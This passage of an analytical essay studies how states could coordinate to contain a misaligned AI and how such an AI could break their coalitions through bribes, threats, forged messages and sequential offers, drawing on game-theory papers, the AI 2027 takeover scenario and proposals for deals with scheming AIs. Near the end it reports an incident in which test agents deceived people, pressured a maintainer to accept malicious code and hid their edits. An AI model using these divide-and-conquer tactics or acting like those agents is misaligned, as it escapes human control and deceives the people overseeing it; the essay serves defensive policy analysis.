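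A permanent system of control over AI would face this problem, because its terms might determine the balance of economic and military power for decades. In an emergency shutdown lasting a week, states would have less to gain by haggling, but they would also have little time to punish anyone who cheated. Weakest-link tasks make the bargaining harder still. If one state's refusal can ruin the whole effort, every state has a veto and can ask for something in return for not using it. Even after the agreement is in force, a state could threaten to leave unless the others improve its terms.

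### Catastrophe with a known and an unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that the prospect of disaster can make people drop such disputes, but that this depends on whether they know how much they must do to avoid it. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg to play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. The students did not know that the game represented climate negotiations.

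Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each, paid from a personal fund of €11. Every chip in the pool earned each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed too little, a catastrophe cost every player a further sum. Players also had a separate €20, which they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would lose money overall. Before contributing, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but neither was binding.

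In the basic treatment, the group needed 150 chips to prevent a loss of €15 per player. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15, but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. In the fourth, both were uncertain. A computerized spinning wheel determined the uncertain amounts after the players had contributed.

| | Average group target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
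|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both known | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Loss uncertain | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold uncertain | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both uncertain | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged. Two groups in the basic treatment failed, each because one person contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, players proposed and pledged more but contributed about half as much, and at least three-quarters of them broke their pledges. Only four of the 20 groups passed the 100 chips below which catastrophe was certain. Those four still faced an 80 to 93 per cent chance of catastrophe, and all of them lost when the wheel was spun.

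The payoffs explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is 150 and every player is about to contribute 15 chips. A player who keeps back one of the expensive chips saves €1 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the probability of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player who contributes the chip, who also gets €0.05 back for contributing it. Since the chip costs €1, the player loses €0.80, even though the group as a whole gains €2 from it. Each player would have gone home with €30 if all had contributed everything, and with €16 if none had contributed anything.

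With a known threshold, then, no outside authority has to punish anyone for backing out, because backing out would bring on the catastrophe. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement". Uncertainty about the threshold removes most of this deterrent.

The amount of uncertainty matters too. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would survive a little uncertainty about the threshold but collapse beyond a certain point, and their experiment strongly supported this. In the 2012 game, a player gains by adding the last expensive chip only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips, but they spanned 100. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that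 groups in such experiments cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

Something similar could happen with AI. Nobody knows how many risky training runs the world can safely allow, or how much computing power a misaligned system would need before people could no longer stop it. If the range of plausible answers is wide, a company that cancels one training run will seem to make little difference to the risk, and governments may agree on an ambitious goal but few may do enough to meet it. The experiment also suggests that research narrowing the range could have little effect on behaviour for a long time and then a large one.

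The comparison has limits, some of which make cooperation easier for governments and some harder. The students had equal resources, played once for small sums and could exchange only numbers, while governments can argue, inspect one another and punish cheats. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements that don't rely on fear of catastrophe. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it, so joining was worthwhile for each country as long as the others joined. But even the players who didn't know the size of the loss knew that it would be at least €10, whereas governments disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is possible at all. Unlike the spinning wheel in the experiment, a misaligned AI could also mislead people by hiding how close it was to escaping control.

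The experiment concerns tasks in which contributions add up, so it provides little evidence about detection, where one contribution may be enough, or about refuge, where the effort may fail even if nearly everyone contributes.

### Many defenders with no common command

Given these obstacles, containment would be more promising if it required less agreement. One branch of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, ends with an AI called Consensus-1 in control of the world. In mid-2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and uses drones to kill the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the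 same. He points out that people cure cancer and ageing by 2029 in the same scenario. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

He estimates that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases to a quarter, that telling people at once when they are infected could cut it to a third, and that even a simple boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut transmission by a factor of 18. If each carrier of a disease would otherwise infect 15 people, each would then infect fewer than one on average, and the disease would die out. These are rough guesses about technologies not yet in wide use. But contributions to this task add up, so the measures would do some good even if many countries neglected them.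 People in well-ventilated buildings would also be safer, which weakens the temptation to free-ride.

The task also depends on what the AI has to achieve. An AI that only wants to survive needs just one refuge, so humanity faces a weakest-link task. An AI that wants to defeat everyone at once has to overcome every defender, so a single defence that holds can spoil its plan. Suppose the world has 20 separate security zones and the AI has a 90 per cent chance of defeating each. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all 20 is only about 12 per cent. Buterin argues that a high probability of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking at all, though he doesn't claim that humans would win such a war cleanly.

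He gives three preconditions for this kind of defence. Local authorities must run the world's physical security without all being controlled by the leading AI. The AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so thoroughly that nobody wants to mount a defence. These are largely the conditions for the zones to be independent. If they all use software with a flaw that would open every zone, an AI with a 90 per cent chance of finding it has a 90 per cent chance of defeating them all.

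Buterin is hopeful about the second condition because he expects that developers will eventually have AI tools that find every serious bug in critical software before release. He concedes that this is more optimistic than the mainstream view among very smart people in cybersecurity, and that in the short term an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws. For the third condition, he wants individuals, or at least the officials and programmers who make the important decisions, to have their own AIs to warn them of manipulation.

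A central command would make some of these defences easier to organize, but Buterin thinks a powerful AI could take over a top-down system and use it to attack. A worldwide shutdown authority would need power over every data centre, and an AI that deceived or captured the authority would have that power too.

In the online discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) accepts that events would probably be messier than his scenario, but he doubts that there would be enough independent defenders. He expects a few companies to hold most of the power by that stage, and AIs six months behind the leader may be too weak to stop it. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would also need an aligned AI. The researcher Abram Demski similarly objects in the same discussion that the defensive tools would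 themselves come from AIs. AIs built by different companies with similar methods and data might share the same faults, so thousands of separate tools could fail together.

Tom Davidson, another participant, thought a six-month lag might not matter, because an attacker would also need years to install physical infrastructure. He also proposed a way to catch an AI that secretly withholds defensive ideas. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo replied that some employees would conclude that the AI was hostile but would fail to persuade enough colleagues, because its behaviour could also look like reasonable disagreement. Davidson's test might therefore detect a hostile AI without leading to a shutdown, since whoever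 controls the data centre would also have to accept the evidence.

Buterin and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much defenders can achieve without going after the threat itself. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agrees that defence is preferable where it is feasible, but argues that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone invulnerable. Good defences reduce what an AI can do from a refuge, but it can still use the refuge to prepare another attempt. Even Buterin looks to joint action for the weakest-link task of refraining. He wants to slow the arrival of superintelligent AI, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he warns that exempting military projects might increase the risk.

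### Rivals who stop one another's projects

Rivalry might make a treaty on restraint less necessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Knowing this, states would hesitate to start such a project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against critics and argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

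Under this arrangement, refraining becomes a best-shot task, because one rival is enough to detect a dangerous project and disable it. Without sabotage, every capable state would have to hold back voluntarily. Sabotage also doesn't require rivals to trust one another or negotiate a long treaty. Free-riding is less of a problem than in most best-shot tasks, since a state that fears domination by a rival has its own reasons to act.

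The arrangement also makes mistakes more likely. If any one of several rivals can stop a project, the most suspicious one decides whether it continues. Suppose five states each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If they judge independently, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will attack it. Requiring three of the five to agree would reduce that to less than 1 per cent, but it would bring back the need for a joint decision. A mistaken attack on a data centre could also start a war, which would make later cooperation against a misaligned AI much harder.

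Deterrence also works better against a state than against an AI that has escaped its owners. A government can weigh the loss of its data centres against what it hopes to gain, and its rivals know roughly where those data centres are. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that deterrence assumes rational actors and that releasing a single AI may be enough for disaster. Rivals might also fail to sabotage a project that seems too modest to threaten them, even if it produces a misaligned system. Once such a system has copied itself to scattered data centres, someone has to deny it access to all of them, including those in states that would regard a foreign attack as an act of war.

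## How an outsider can break up a coalition with bribes, threats and separate offers

Free-riding, the fear of joining alone and disputes over terms would hamper a coalition against a misaligned AI even if the AI did nothing. The AI would also have reason to make these problems worse, because it would be an outsider, meaning a non-member that gains if the coalition fails.

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) classify the methods that outsiders use to stop others from cooperating against them. An outsider can sabotage the others' communication channels, pay bribes, or penalise those who cooperate. Their examples range from labour disputes and lawsuits to imperial rule. Posner and colleagues allow that dividing people can sometimes benefit society. Competition authorities, for instance, break up price-fixing cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses.

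### Three attacks on a joint shutdown

All three methods work against a coalition in the ten-state stag hunt, where each state gains 10 if all ten close their data centres, 4 if it keeps its own open, and 0 if it closes its own but another state does not.

A state that is sure the other nine will join gives up 6 by leaving, so the AI can get it to leave by paying just over 6. If the other nine have already closed their data centres, each of them loses 10, so the AI has spent about 6 to destroy benefits worth 90. Any doubt among the members makes the bribe cheaper. A state that thinks each of the others has a 95 per cent chance of joining expects a benefit of only 6.3 from joining, instead of 10, so the AI can bribe it to leave with just over 2.3.

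A threat can have the same effect. If the AI threatens one state with a loss of just over 6 for joining, and the state believes the AI would do it, the state will not join and the AI never has to act on the threat. The AI does need some way to cause the loss, such as an attack on the state's power grid.

Interfering with communication may take the fewest resources. A state that is 95 per cent confident in each of the others should join. If forged messages or severed lines reduce its confidence to 85 per cent, joining is worth only 2.3 and it should hold back. A rumour that one unnamed member has sold out could have this effect even if nobody has been paid.

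People do not always discount such messages as much as they should. *Third-party manipulation of conflict* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2017) reports an experiment in which an interested third party with private information sent a public message to two players in a conflict. A hawkish message made the players more likely to act hawkishly, and a dovish one made them less likely to. They responded similarly whatever the third party stood to gain. The researchers think the message worked as a focal point, giving each player a guess about what the other would do. An AI's message to two rival governments could work the same way, even if both knew it came from the AI.

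### A bribe that costs almost nothing

Six units is already a low price for ruining a coalition, but under some conditions an outsider can pay far less. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows how an outsider can buy a committee's decision for almost nothing.

Suppose three officials decide by majority vote whether to give a misaligned AI access to the internet. All three oppose it, and each would lose 1 if the proposal passed. The AI promises each official 1.1 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive, and 0.01 for a yes vote that does not. A yes vote is decisive if exactly one of the other two officials also votes yes. Each official then faces these payoffs:

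| What the other two do | Payoff from voting no | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both vote no | 0 | 0.01 |
| One votes yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| Both vote yes | −1 | −0.99 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all three officials vote yes. Because the proposal passes three to none, no single vote is decisive and the AI owes only 0.03 in total. Each official loses 0.99 on a proposal they could have voted down together.

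The bribe can work even if the voters understand all this in advance. If they promise one another beforehand to vote no, each can gain 0.01 by breaking the promise. The bribe has turned the vote into a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody defected. Dal Bó concludes that talk alone does not help.

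Dal Bó's example is a property developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours. A single owner would demand full compensation for losing it, but the three together get practically nothing because none of them controls the outcome. The method works on committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity, even when the outsider gains much less than the members lose. He suggests it may help explain why some American interest groups have received political benefits worth about 10,000 times what they spent, though legislators may have had other reasons to favour those groups.

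The same device makes the ten-state coalition cheaper to break. The AI promises each of two states 6.1 for staying out if the other nine all join, and 0.1 for staying out otherwise. If the other nine all join, a state gets 10.1 by staying out and 10 by joining. If they don't, it gets 4.1 by staying out and 0 by joining. Both states therefore stay out, and since each is one of the other's nine, the AI owes each of them only 0.1, or 0.2 in total.

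Approaching more members than necessary adds a risk that the model leaves out, which is that any of them may report the offer. If each state has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the other, approaching two states instead of one raises the chance of exposure from 20 to 36 per cent. A report would warn the coalition, but it might also make members wonder who else had received an offer and kept quiet.

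Dal Bó's method fails when the outsider needs every member's vote, because each vote is then decisive and the outsider has to pay for it in full. If a shutdown requires the agreement of all ten states, the AI can block it by getting one to defect. But if the AI has to silence five companies, any of which could expose it, it needs all five, and each company knows that its own silence would be decisive. Preventing detection with bribes is therefore harder than preventing a joint shutdown. A coalition can sometimes use this to its advantage by choosing what happens when its members disagree. If ten states hold a captured system and it stays off until all ten consent to restart it, the AI has to win over all ten.

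### Separate offers, one after another

An outsider can also exploit the order in which it makes its offers. *Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) studies an outsider who signs contracts with members of a group when each contract weakens the position of those who have not signed.

Suppose that each state which stays free of an AI's influence gets one unit of benefit for every state still free, including itself. With ten free states, each gets 10. The AI makes simultaneous offers of just over 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 to five of them. The state offered just over 10 accepts, because it can't get more than 10 by refusing. The state offered just over 9 can predict this, so it expects at most nine states to stay free and accepts too. By the same reasoning, all five accept, for a total of just over 40. The AI then approaches the other five one at a time. Each expects that if it refuses,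 the AI will win over the rest and leave it as the only free state, with a benefit of 1, so it accepts slightly more than 1. In total, the AI gives the ten states about 45 to give up benefits worth 100.

Genicot and Ray found that this pattern holds in general. The outsider makes good offers to several members at once, then much worse ones to the remaining members in turn. If the outsider can return to members who have refused, the members can sometimes hold out for a while, but they eventually give in. Even very patient members end up with clearly less than they would have had if everyone had stayed free.

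Lawsuits show how the pressure arises when people share a cost. *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, by Spier and Che, models one defendant facing several plaintiffs, with fixed costs of going to court. Suppose two plaintiffs have claims of 10 each and a trial costs 12. If they sue together, they gain 8, or 4 each, but either would lose 2 by suing alone. The defendant offers one plaintiff slightly more than 4, and that plaintiff accepts. The other can no longer gain by suing, so they settle for almost nothing. The defendant therefore pays about 4 to settle claims that were jointly worth 8 to the plaintiffs.

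Spier and Che find that plaintiffs lose more in this way when there are more of them, and also when the defendant approaches them one after another. States that share the cost of monitoring AI systems would be in a similar position. Each state that made a private deal with an AI would leave the others with more to pay, until the last few could no longer afford to continue monitoring.

### Defences and what they need

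Dal Bó's method assumes that the outsider can see how everyone votes and can make one member's payment depend on the votes of others. It also assumes that the members care about the result but not about how they themselves vote, and that they can't make binding contracts with one another. If any of these assumptions fails, the committee costs more to buy. For the three officials, who each lose 1 if the proposal passes, the prices are as follows.

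| Defence | Cheapest way to buy the vote | What the defence needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost nothing | |
| Payments cannot depend on how other members vote | About 2 | Votes that the outsider cannot see, or offers too simple to carry such conditions |
| Each official loses a further 0.5 by voting yes | About 1.5 | Public votes, and people who will punish a bad one |
| The officials can switch to unanimity if all three agree | About 1 | A secret vote on the rule before the main vote |
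| Yes-voters must compensate no-voters | As high as the officials choose | Enough money, and someone to enforce the contract |

Simple offers cost 2 because the outsider must fully compensate two members. But *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) found that even simple offers can be cheap when members don't know how strongly the others object. In the paper's example, each of three members would lose an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and only that member knows the amount. Buying two members for certain costs 1 each, or 2 in total, while buying all three costs 8/27 each, or about 0.89 in total.

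Offering a third bribe saves the outsider money because it makes each vote less likely to be decisive. A member who would lose *v* weighs the bribe against *v* times the chance that her vote is decisive. Suppose the members vote yes whenever their loss is below some cutoff *x*. The chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is then 2*x*(1 − *x*), so a member whose loss is exactly *x* has an expected loss of 2*x*²(1 − *x*) from voting yes. This expected loss is largest when *x* is two-thirds, where it equals 8/27. If the bribe is any higher, every member at the cutoff prefers to take it, so the cutoff keeps rising until everyone votes yes. The outsider doesn't need to make complicated promises or know how much any individual member would lose.

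Individual accountability is most useful when it is strong. If each official lost a further 4 by voting yes, perhaps because voters would remove her from office, the AI would have to pay about 10. But accountability requires public votes, and public votes let the outsider check whether it got the votes it paid for. Dal Bó therefore recommends secret ballots when members care mainly about the result, as in general elections, and open ones when members answer to someone for how they vote, as in legislatures. The choice is harder against an AI, because a ballot is secret from it only if it can't read the officials' messages or the machine that counts the votes.

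Binding agreements are the strongest defence on the list. The three officials could sign a contract under which anyone who votes yes pays those who vote no a sum larger than any bribe. Dal Bó thinks political parties partly serve this purpose in legislatures, since a party can discipline members who break a deal. States have no court above them that can reliably collect such a sum. They could partly make up for this by depositing money in advance, or by agreeing to restrict trade with any member that leaves, as the Montreal Protocol did with countries outside it.

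Members may also change the voting rule. If the committee's constitution lets any official demand unanimity, the AI has to compensate all three, and it can no longer profit from a proposal that harms them more than it benefits the AI. This protects a committee that is deciding whether to release a system, but it would badly weaken one that is trying to shut a system down, because the AI could block the shutdown by bribing one official.

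Spier and Che write that plaintiffs can protect themselves with payments among themselves, voting rules, and covenants to reject offers that favour some over others. If the ten states signed such a covenant, the AI would have to offer each of them a little over 6, for a total of more than 60. But it could comply with the covenant and still use Dal Bó's device, by promising each state 6.1 for staying out if the other nine joined and 0.1 otherwise. All ten would stay out, and the AI would pay a total of 1. The covenant would therefore also have to forbid conditional payments.

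The other nine states could also outbid the AI, since they stand to lose 90 and it offers only about 6. But a state could then falsely claim to have received an offer and ask for compensation to stay. Nine governments bargaining with a tenth over a secret bribe that might not exist would face all the delays that Fearon describes.

### How people resist in the laboratory

These models assume that people care only about their own payoffs. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) tested how real people respond to a leader who tries to divide them. They ran experiments with 378 participants at two universities and added data on 144 from an earlier study.

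Each group had a leader and two responders. The leader could take 6 from one responder, the victim. Half of that was destroyed, and the leader kept 2 and gave 1 to the other responder, the beneficiary. The two responders then decided at the same time whether to challenge the leader. A challenge worked only if both joined it, and a responder who challenged lost something whether or not it worked. A selfish beneficiary would never challenge, so a selfish victim wouldn't either. The leader could also take from both responders at once, which gave them a common interest in resisting.

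Leaders soon learned to divide the responders. In the first ten rounds, the responders jointly defeated 69 per cent of leaders' attempts to take from both of them. After that, more than 95 per cent of leaders' attempts targeted one responder and rewarded the other.

In some sessions, the responders could tell each other whether they intended to challenge, in non-binding messages that the leader couldn't see. Where participants met new partners every round, leaders took from someone in 92.5 per cent of the later rounds without messages and in 75.3 per cent with them. Where the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds, the rate was 67.4 per cent without messages and less than 45 per cent with them. The messages reduced the taking, contrary to the prediction for purely selfish players, because some beneficiaries were willing to pay to stop the leader and could now tell the victim so.

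The beneficiary's message mattered most. When both responders said they would challenge, both did so 48 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the treatment. When the beneficiary didn't announce a challenge, the two almost never resisted together, whatever the victim said. Likewise, an injured state's call for help may achieve little until a state that benefits from the arrangement says it will act.

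Playing repeatedly with the same people helped the responders less than one might expect, because it also helped the leader. In games of eight rounds, nine leaders began by dividing the responders and were challenged only by the beneficiary. Eight of them then made that beneficiary the next victim. When Cason and Mui shuffled the responders' labels each round, so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted, the rate at which beneficiaries challenged in later rounds rose from 12.8 to 30.2 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

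Even with these aids, most attempts to divide people succeeded. When responders could exchange messages and had new partners each round, they jointly resisted only 12.6 per cent of these attempts once they had some practice. The participants were playing for modest sums, and governments facing catastrophe might try harder. But the leader in the experiment couldn't read, forge or block the responders' messages. Private communication and hidden identities, the two conditions that helped, would be hard to secure against an AI that had broken into governments' networks, so officials might have to meet in person.

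### What an AI could offer, and whether anyone would believe it

An AI that had just escaped might have little money, but it could offer knowledge instead. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine AIs offering people a cure for a deadly cancer in return for computing power. A government might prefer intelligence about its rivals, and a company might want help with its next model. Because knowledge can be sold more than once, the AI could sell the same cure to several buyers separately, or charge one of them more for exclusive use. It could negotiate with all of them at once if it had enough computing power to run many copies of itself.

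A misaligned AI's promises would influence people only if they believed them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe the actor will keep it, and points out that the ability to make such commitments has both good and bad uses. It can support treaties and contracts, but also extortion. A human official who receives an offer from a misaligned AI has good reason to doubt it, because she can't sue the AI and knows it may have deceived its own developers.

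In an earlier version of his paper, Dal Bó (2000) shows that doubts about an outsider's promises can weaken its influence, and that a reputation for being rich can save it money. With the cheapest bribe he describes, though, the AI can offset some doubt by promising more. If the three officials see only a 50 per cent chance that the AI will pay for a decisive vote, its promise of 1.1 is worth 0.55 to them, which is too little. The AI can promise 2.2 instead. When the plan works, no vote is decisive, so the larger promise costs it nothing. This stops working once the sum is so large that nobody thinks the AI could pay it. The AI would also have to pay the trifles reliably, perhaps in advance.

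An AI's promises about what it will do after it has won are the hardest to believe. It might offer its helpers safety or a share of power, but once it controlled everything it would have no need to keep its word. Salib and Goldstein make this point about a general peace between humans and AIs. If one side broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to go to court. A careful helper would therefore ask for the reward in advance, but then the AI would have to trust the helper. Both can reduce their risk by trading in small steps and stopping if the other fails to deliver, so the bribes people are most likely to believe would look much like ordinary business.

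That resemblance makes it harder for members of a coalition to tell that an outsider is buying them off. Dal Bó's bribes work even if each member knows only of her own offer. An AI acting through a front company could even hide that it was making an offer. A state might accept a generous investment in a data centre without knowing who was behind it, and later find that closing the data centre had become very expensive. Its officials wouldn't feel they had betrayed anyone, so they wouldn't have the objections that led some of Cason and Mui's beneficiaries to resist.

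But a hidden outsider can't offer an official extra money for a decisive vote without exposing the scheme, because she has to know about the condition to respond to it. The outsider therefore has to rely on simpler inducements, which cost more. Members could make hiding harder by requiring one another to disclose who ultimately owns their AI suppliers and investors. Someone would have to check those disclosures, and a state that welcomed the investment might not want to look closely.

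### Whether a bargain has to be a betrayal

Some deals with an AI could make everyone safer, so a coalition that treats every deal as treason may be making a mistake. Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. An AI company has reason to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ from the company's, and the system has reason to resist. They model the situation as a prisoners' dilemma in which each side's best strategy is to disable the other, though both would be better off at peace.

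They argue that a promise not to shut AIs down would not solve this, because humans could withdraw it as AIs became more capable. They propose instead to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Each exchange would leave both parties slightly better off, and the prospect of many more would make peace more valuable than victory. AIs would also have property to lose, so fines could deter them from fraud and violence.

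The argument works only while humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think. Even if AIs become better than humans at everything, an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks, so it might hire people to do them. But an AI strong enough to take the land and electricity that people use would find taking them more tempting than trade.

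Another difficulty is that Salib and Goldstein's two-sided model treats humanity as one player, while the billions of contracts they hope for would be between AIs and separate people, companies and states. A firm that sells computing power to an AI gets the whole payment but bears only a small part of the added danger. Genicot and Ray's outsider profits from this kind of gap. Courts that made an AI's honest promises credible would also make its bribes more credible, unless they could tell the two apart. Salib and Goldstein think the worry that AIs would use contracts to gain power is less serious than it looks. They also want the law to punish AIs for seeking power, but this would require joint enforcement by many of the same parties that profit from selling to AIs.

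A member's bargain with an AI is a betrayal if it trades away something the other members rely on, as when a state secretly shelters an AI in return for technology. A coalition can openly offer an AI computing power for useful work without betrayal, provided its members have agreed on the terms and can stop the arrangement. Secrecy is a warning sign, but an AI could also publicly propose a trade that gradually made people dependent on it.

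Some researchers want humans to make the offers. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) proposes paying misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over to reveal themselves and to help against more dangerous systems built later. Shlegeris concedes in a summary of the proposal that an AI that could seize power would probably refuse. A weaker one might have no better option. An article in Transformer, *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, reports a similar argument about AIs that might try to seize power but aren't sure they would succeed. If these AIs have no way to cooperate, the argument goes, their only option is conflict.

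When humans offer an AI a deal, the AI has to judge whether they will keep their word. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what an AI perceives and remembers, so it can't easily tell a real offer from a test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, so that the AI needn't rely on promises about the distant future. Divisions among humans would also make their offers less credible. If one company promised an AI safe storage in exchange for a confession, and another company could have the promise overturned, the AI would have little reason to confess.

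Proposals for AI rights differ on how much power humans should keep in such a settlement. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, and of the computing power they need to exist. It treats humanity's ability to switch AIs off as the main reason they would try to take over. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that an AI could have rights and a fair hearing while humans kept the power to shut it down, since courts already balance conflicting rights. A coalition would find the second arrangement much easier to accept, because its members could trade with an AI and still be able to contain it. But a hearing takes time, and an AI that expected to lose could use that time to make separate offers to the people who would have to shut it down.

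## How far AI systems can persuade, deceive and hire people

A misaligned AI's bribes, threats and false messages work only if people respond to them. The AI may need someone to sign a lease, install a server, approve a piece of code or overlook a warning sign. In a 2022 post for Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists deception, threats and sincere promises to treat helpers better once AIs are in charge as ways to get such help. AIs could also give their allies valuable inventions or instructions for making a lot of money. Any property the allies bought for the AIs would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might struggle to recognize the danger.

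Karnofsky thinks AIs might also threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs, or make a deal with a government to defend a piece of territory. Other people might help without knowing it, for example by manufacturing robots with hidden back doors. He calls these scenarios speculative. He also notes that an AI could do some of the work without helpers, since customers can rent computing power without appearing in person.

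His list covers ways an AI might win people over. But some people might help with little prompting, because they are fond of the system, think AI ought to prevail, or want to use it against other people. Their reason for helping also affects what could make them stop.

| Why the person helps | What the AI has to supply | What could end the help |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know whom they are serving | A believable false identity or purpose | Discovering the truth |
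| Is paid | Money or something else of value | A better offer, or fear of punishment |
| Is threatened | A credible way to cause harm | Protection from the threat |
| Is persuaded | Arguments, and time to make them | Counter-arguments, or forgetting |
| Is attached to the system | A long acquaintance | A change in the system's behaviour |
| Believes AI ought to prevail | Very little | Doubts about this particular AI |
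| Wants an advantage over human rivals | The advantage | Fearing the AI more than the rivals |

A helper can have more than one reason, and paid workers often don't know whom they are serving.

### People who work for AI agents

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs, choose workers and pay them. *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, an article in The Decoder, lists early offers of $100 for holding up a sign that read "An AI paid me to hold this sign" and $5 for photographs of things an AI would find fascinating or confusing. The article describes the site as probably a gimmick. RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile only shows that someone signed up.

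*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February 2026. They paid a median of $25 per worker and had drawn about 51,000 applications, with a median of 29 per listing. Some asked for help with fraud, impersonation or manipulating social media. The researchers wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings with only one false alarm, but the site had no such screening.

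About a third of the listings, 99 in all, came through channels built for software. People can use those channels too, so this doesn't prove that AIs posted the listings. But an AI that operates an ordinary web browser would look like a person, so the true share of automated listings could be higher. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for abuse, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents using it in ways their users hadn't approved.

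Workers had even less information. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all those who used the software channels. Workers could see the task but not its ultimate purpose, so they couldn't have known whether they were serving a misaligned AI.

Attracting applicants is easier than getting work done. Posters had marked only 37 of the listings as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker in any of the available places. One of the researchers did a trivial task to test the process, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

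An AI agent called Luna has managed people for longer. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna posted jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. AI Directory, a minor website, reports that Andon Labs said Luna did not tell applicants it was an AI.

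Fortune (2026) reported that the shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Someone who takes a job directly from an AI agent may have no such human employer to hold responsible if something goes wrong. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognizes such an agent as a person, and that nobody wrote contract or labour law with this arrangement in mind.

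These cases show that people will take ordinary jobs from an AI, sometimes without knowing it is an AI, but they don't show that many people would knowingly help one escape human control. An AI might not need people to help knowingly, though, if most of the jobs in its plan looked harmless to those doing them.

### A software maintainer who refused

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not approved. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

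In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposed change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also sent messages and files directly to other people. A member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

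If the maintainer had approved the code, they would have helped the agent unknowingly, without being rewarded or sympathizing with it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its assigned task. The case therefore shows that the agent would manipulate people, but not that it planned to take power.

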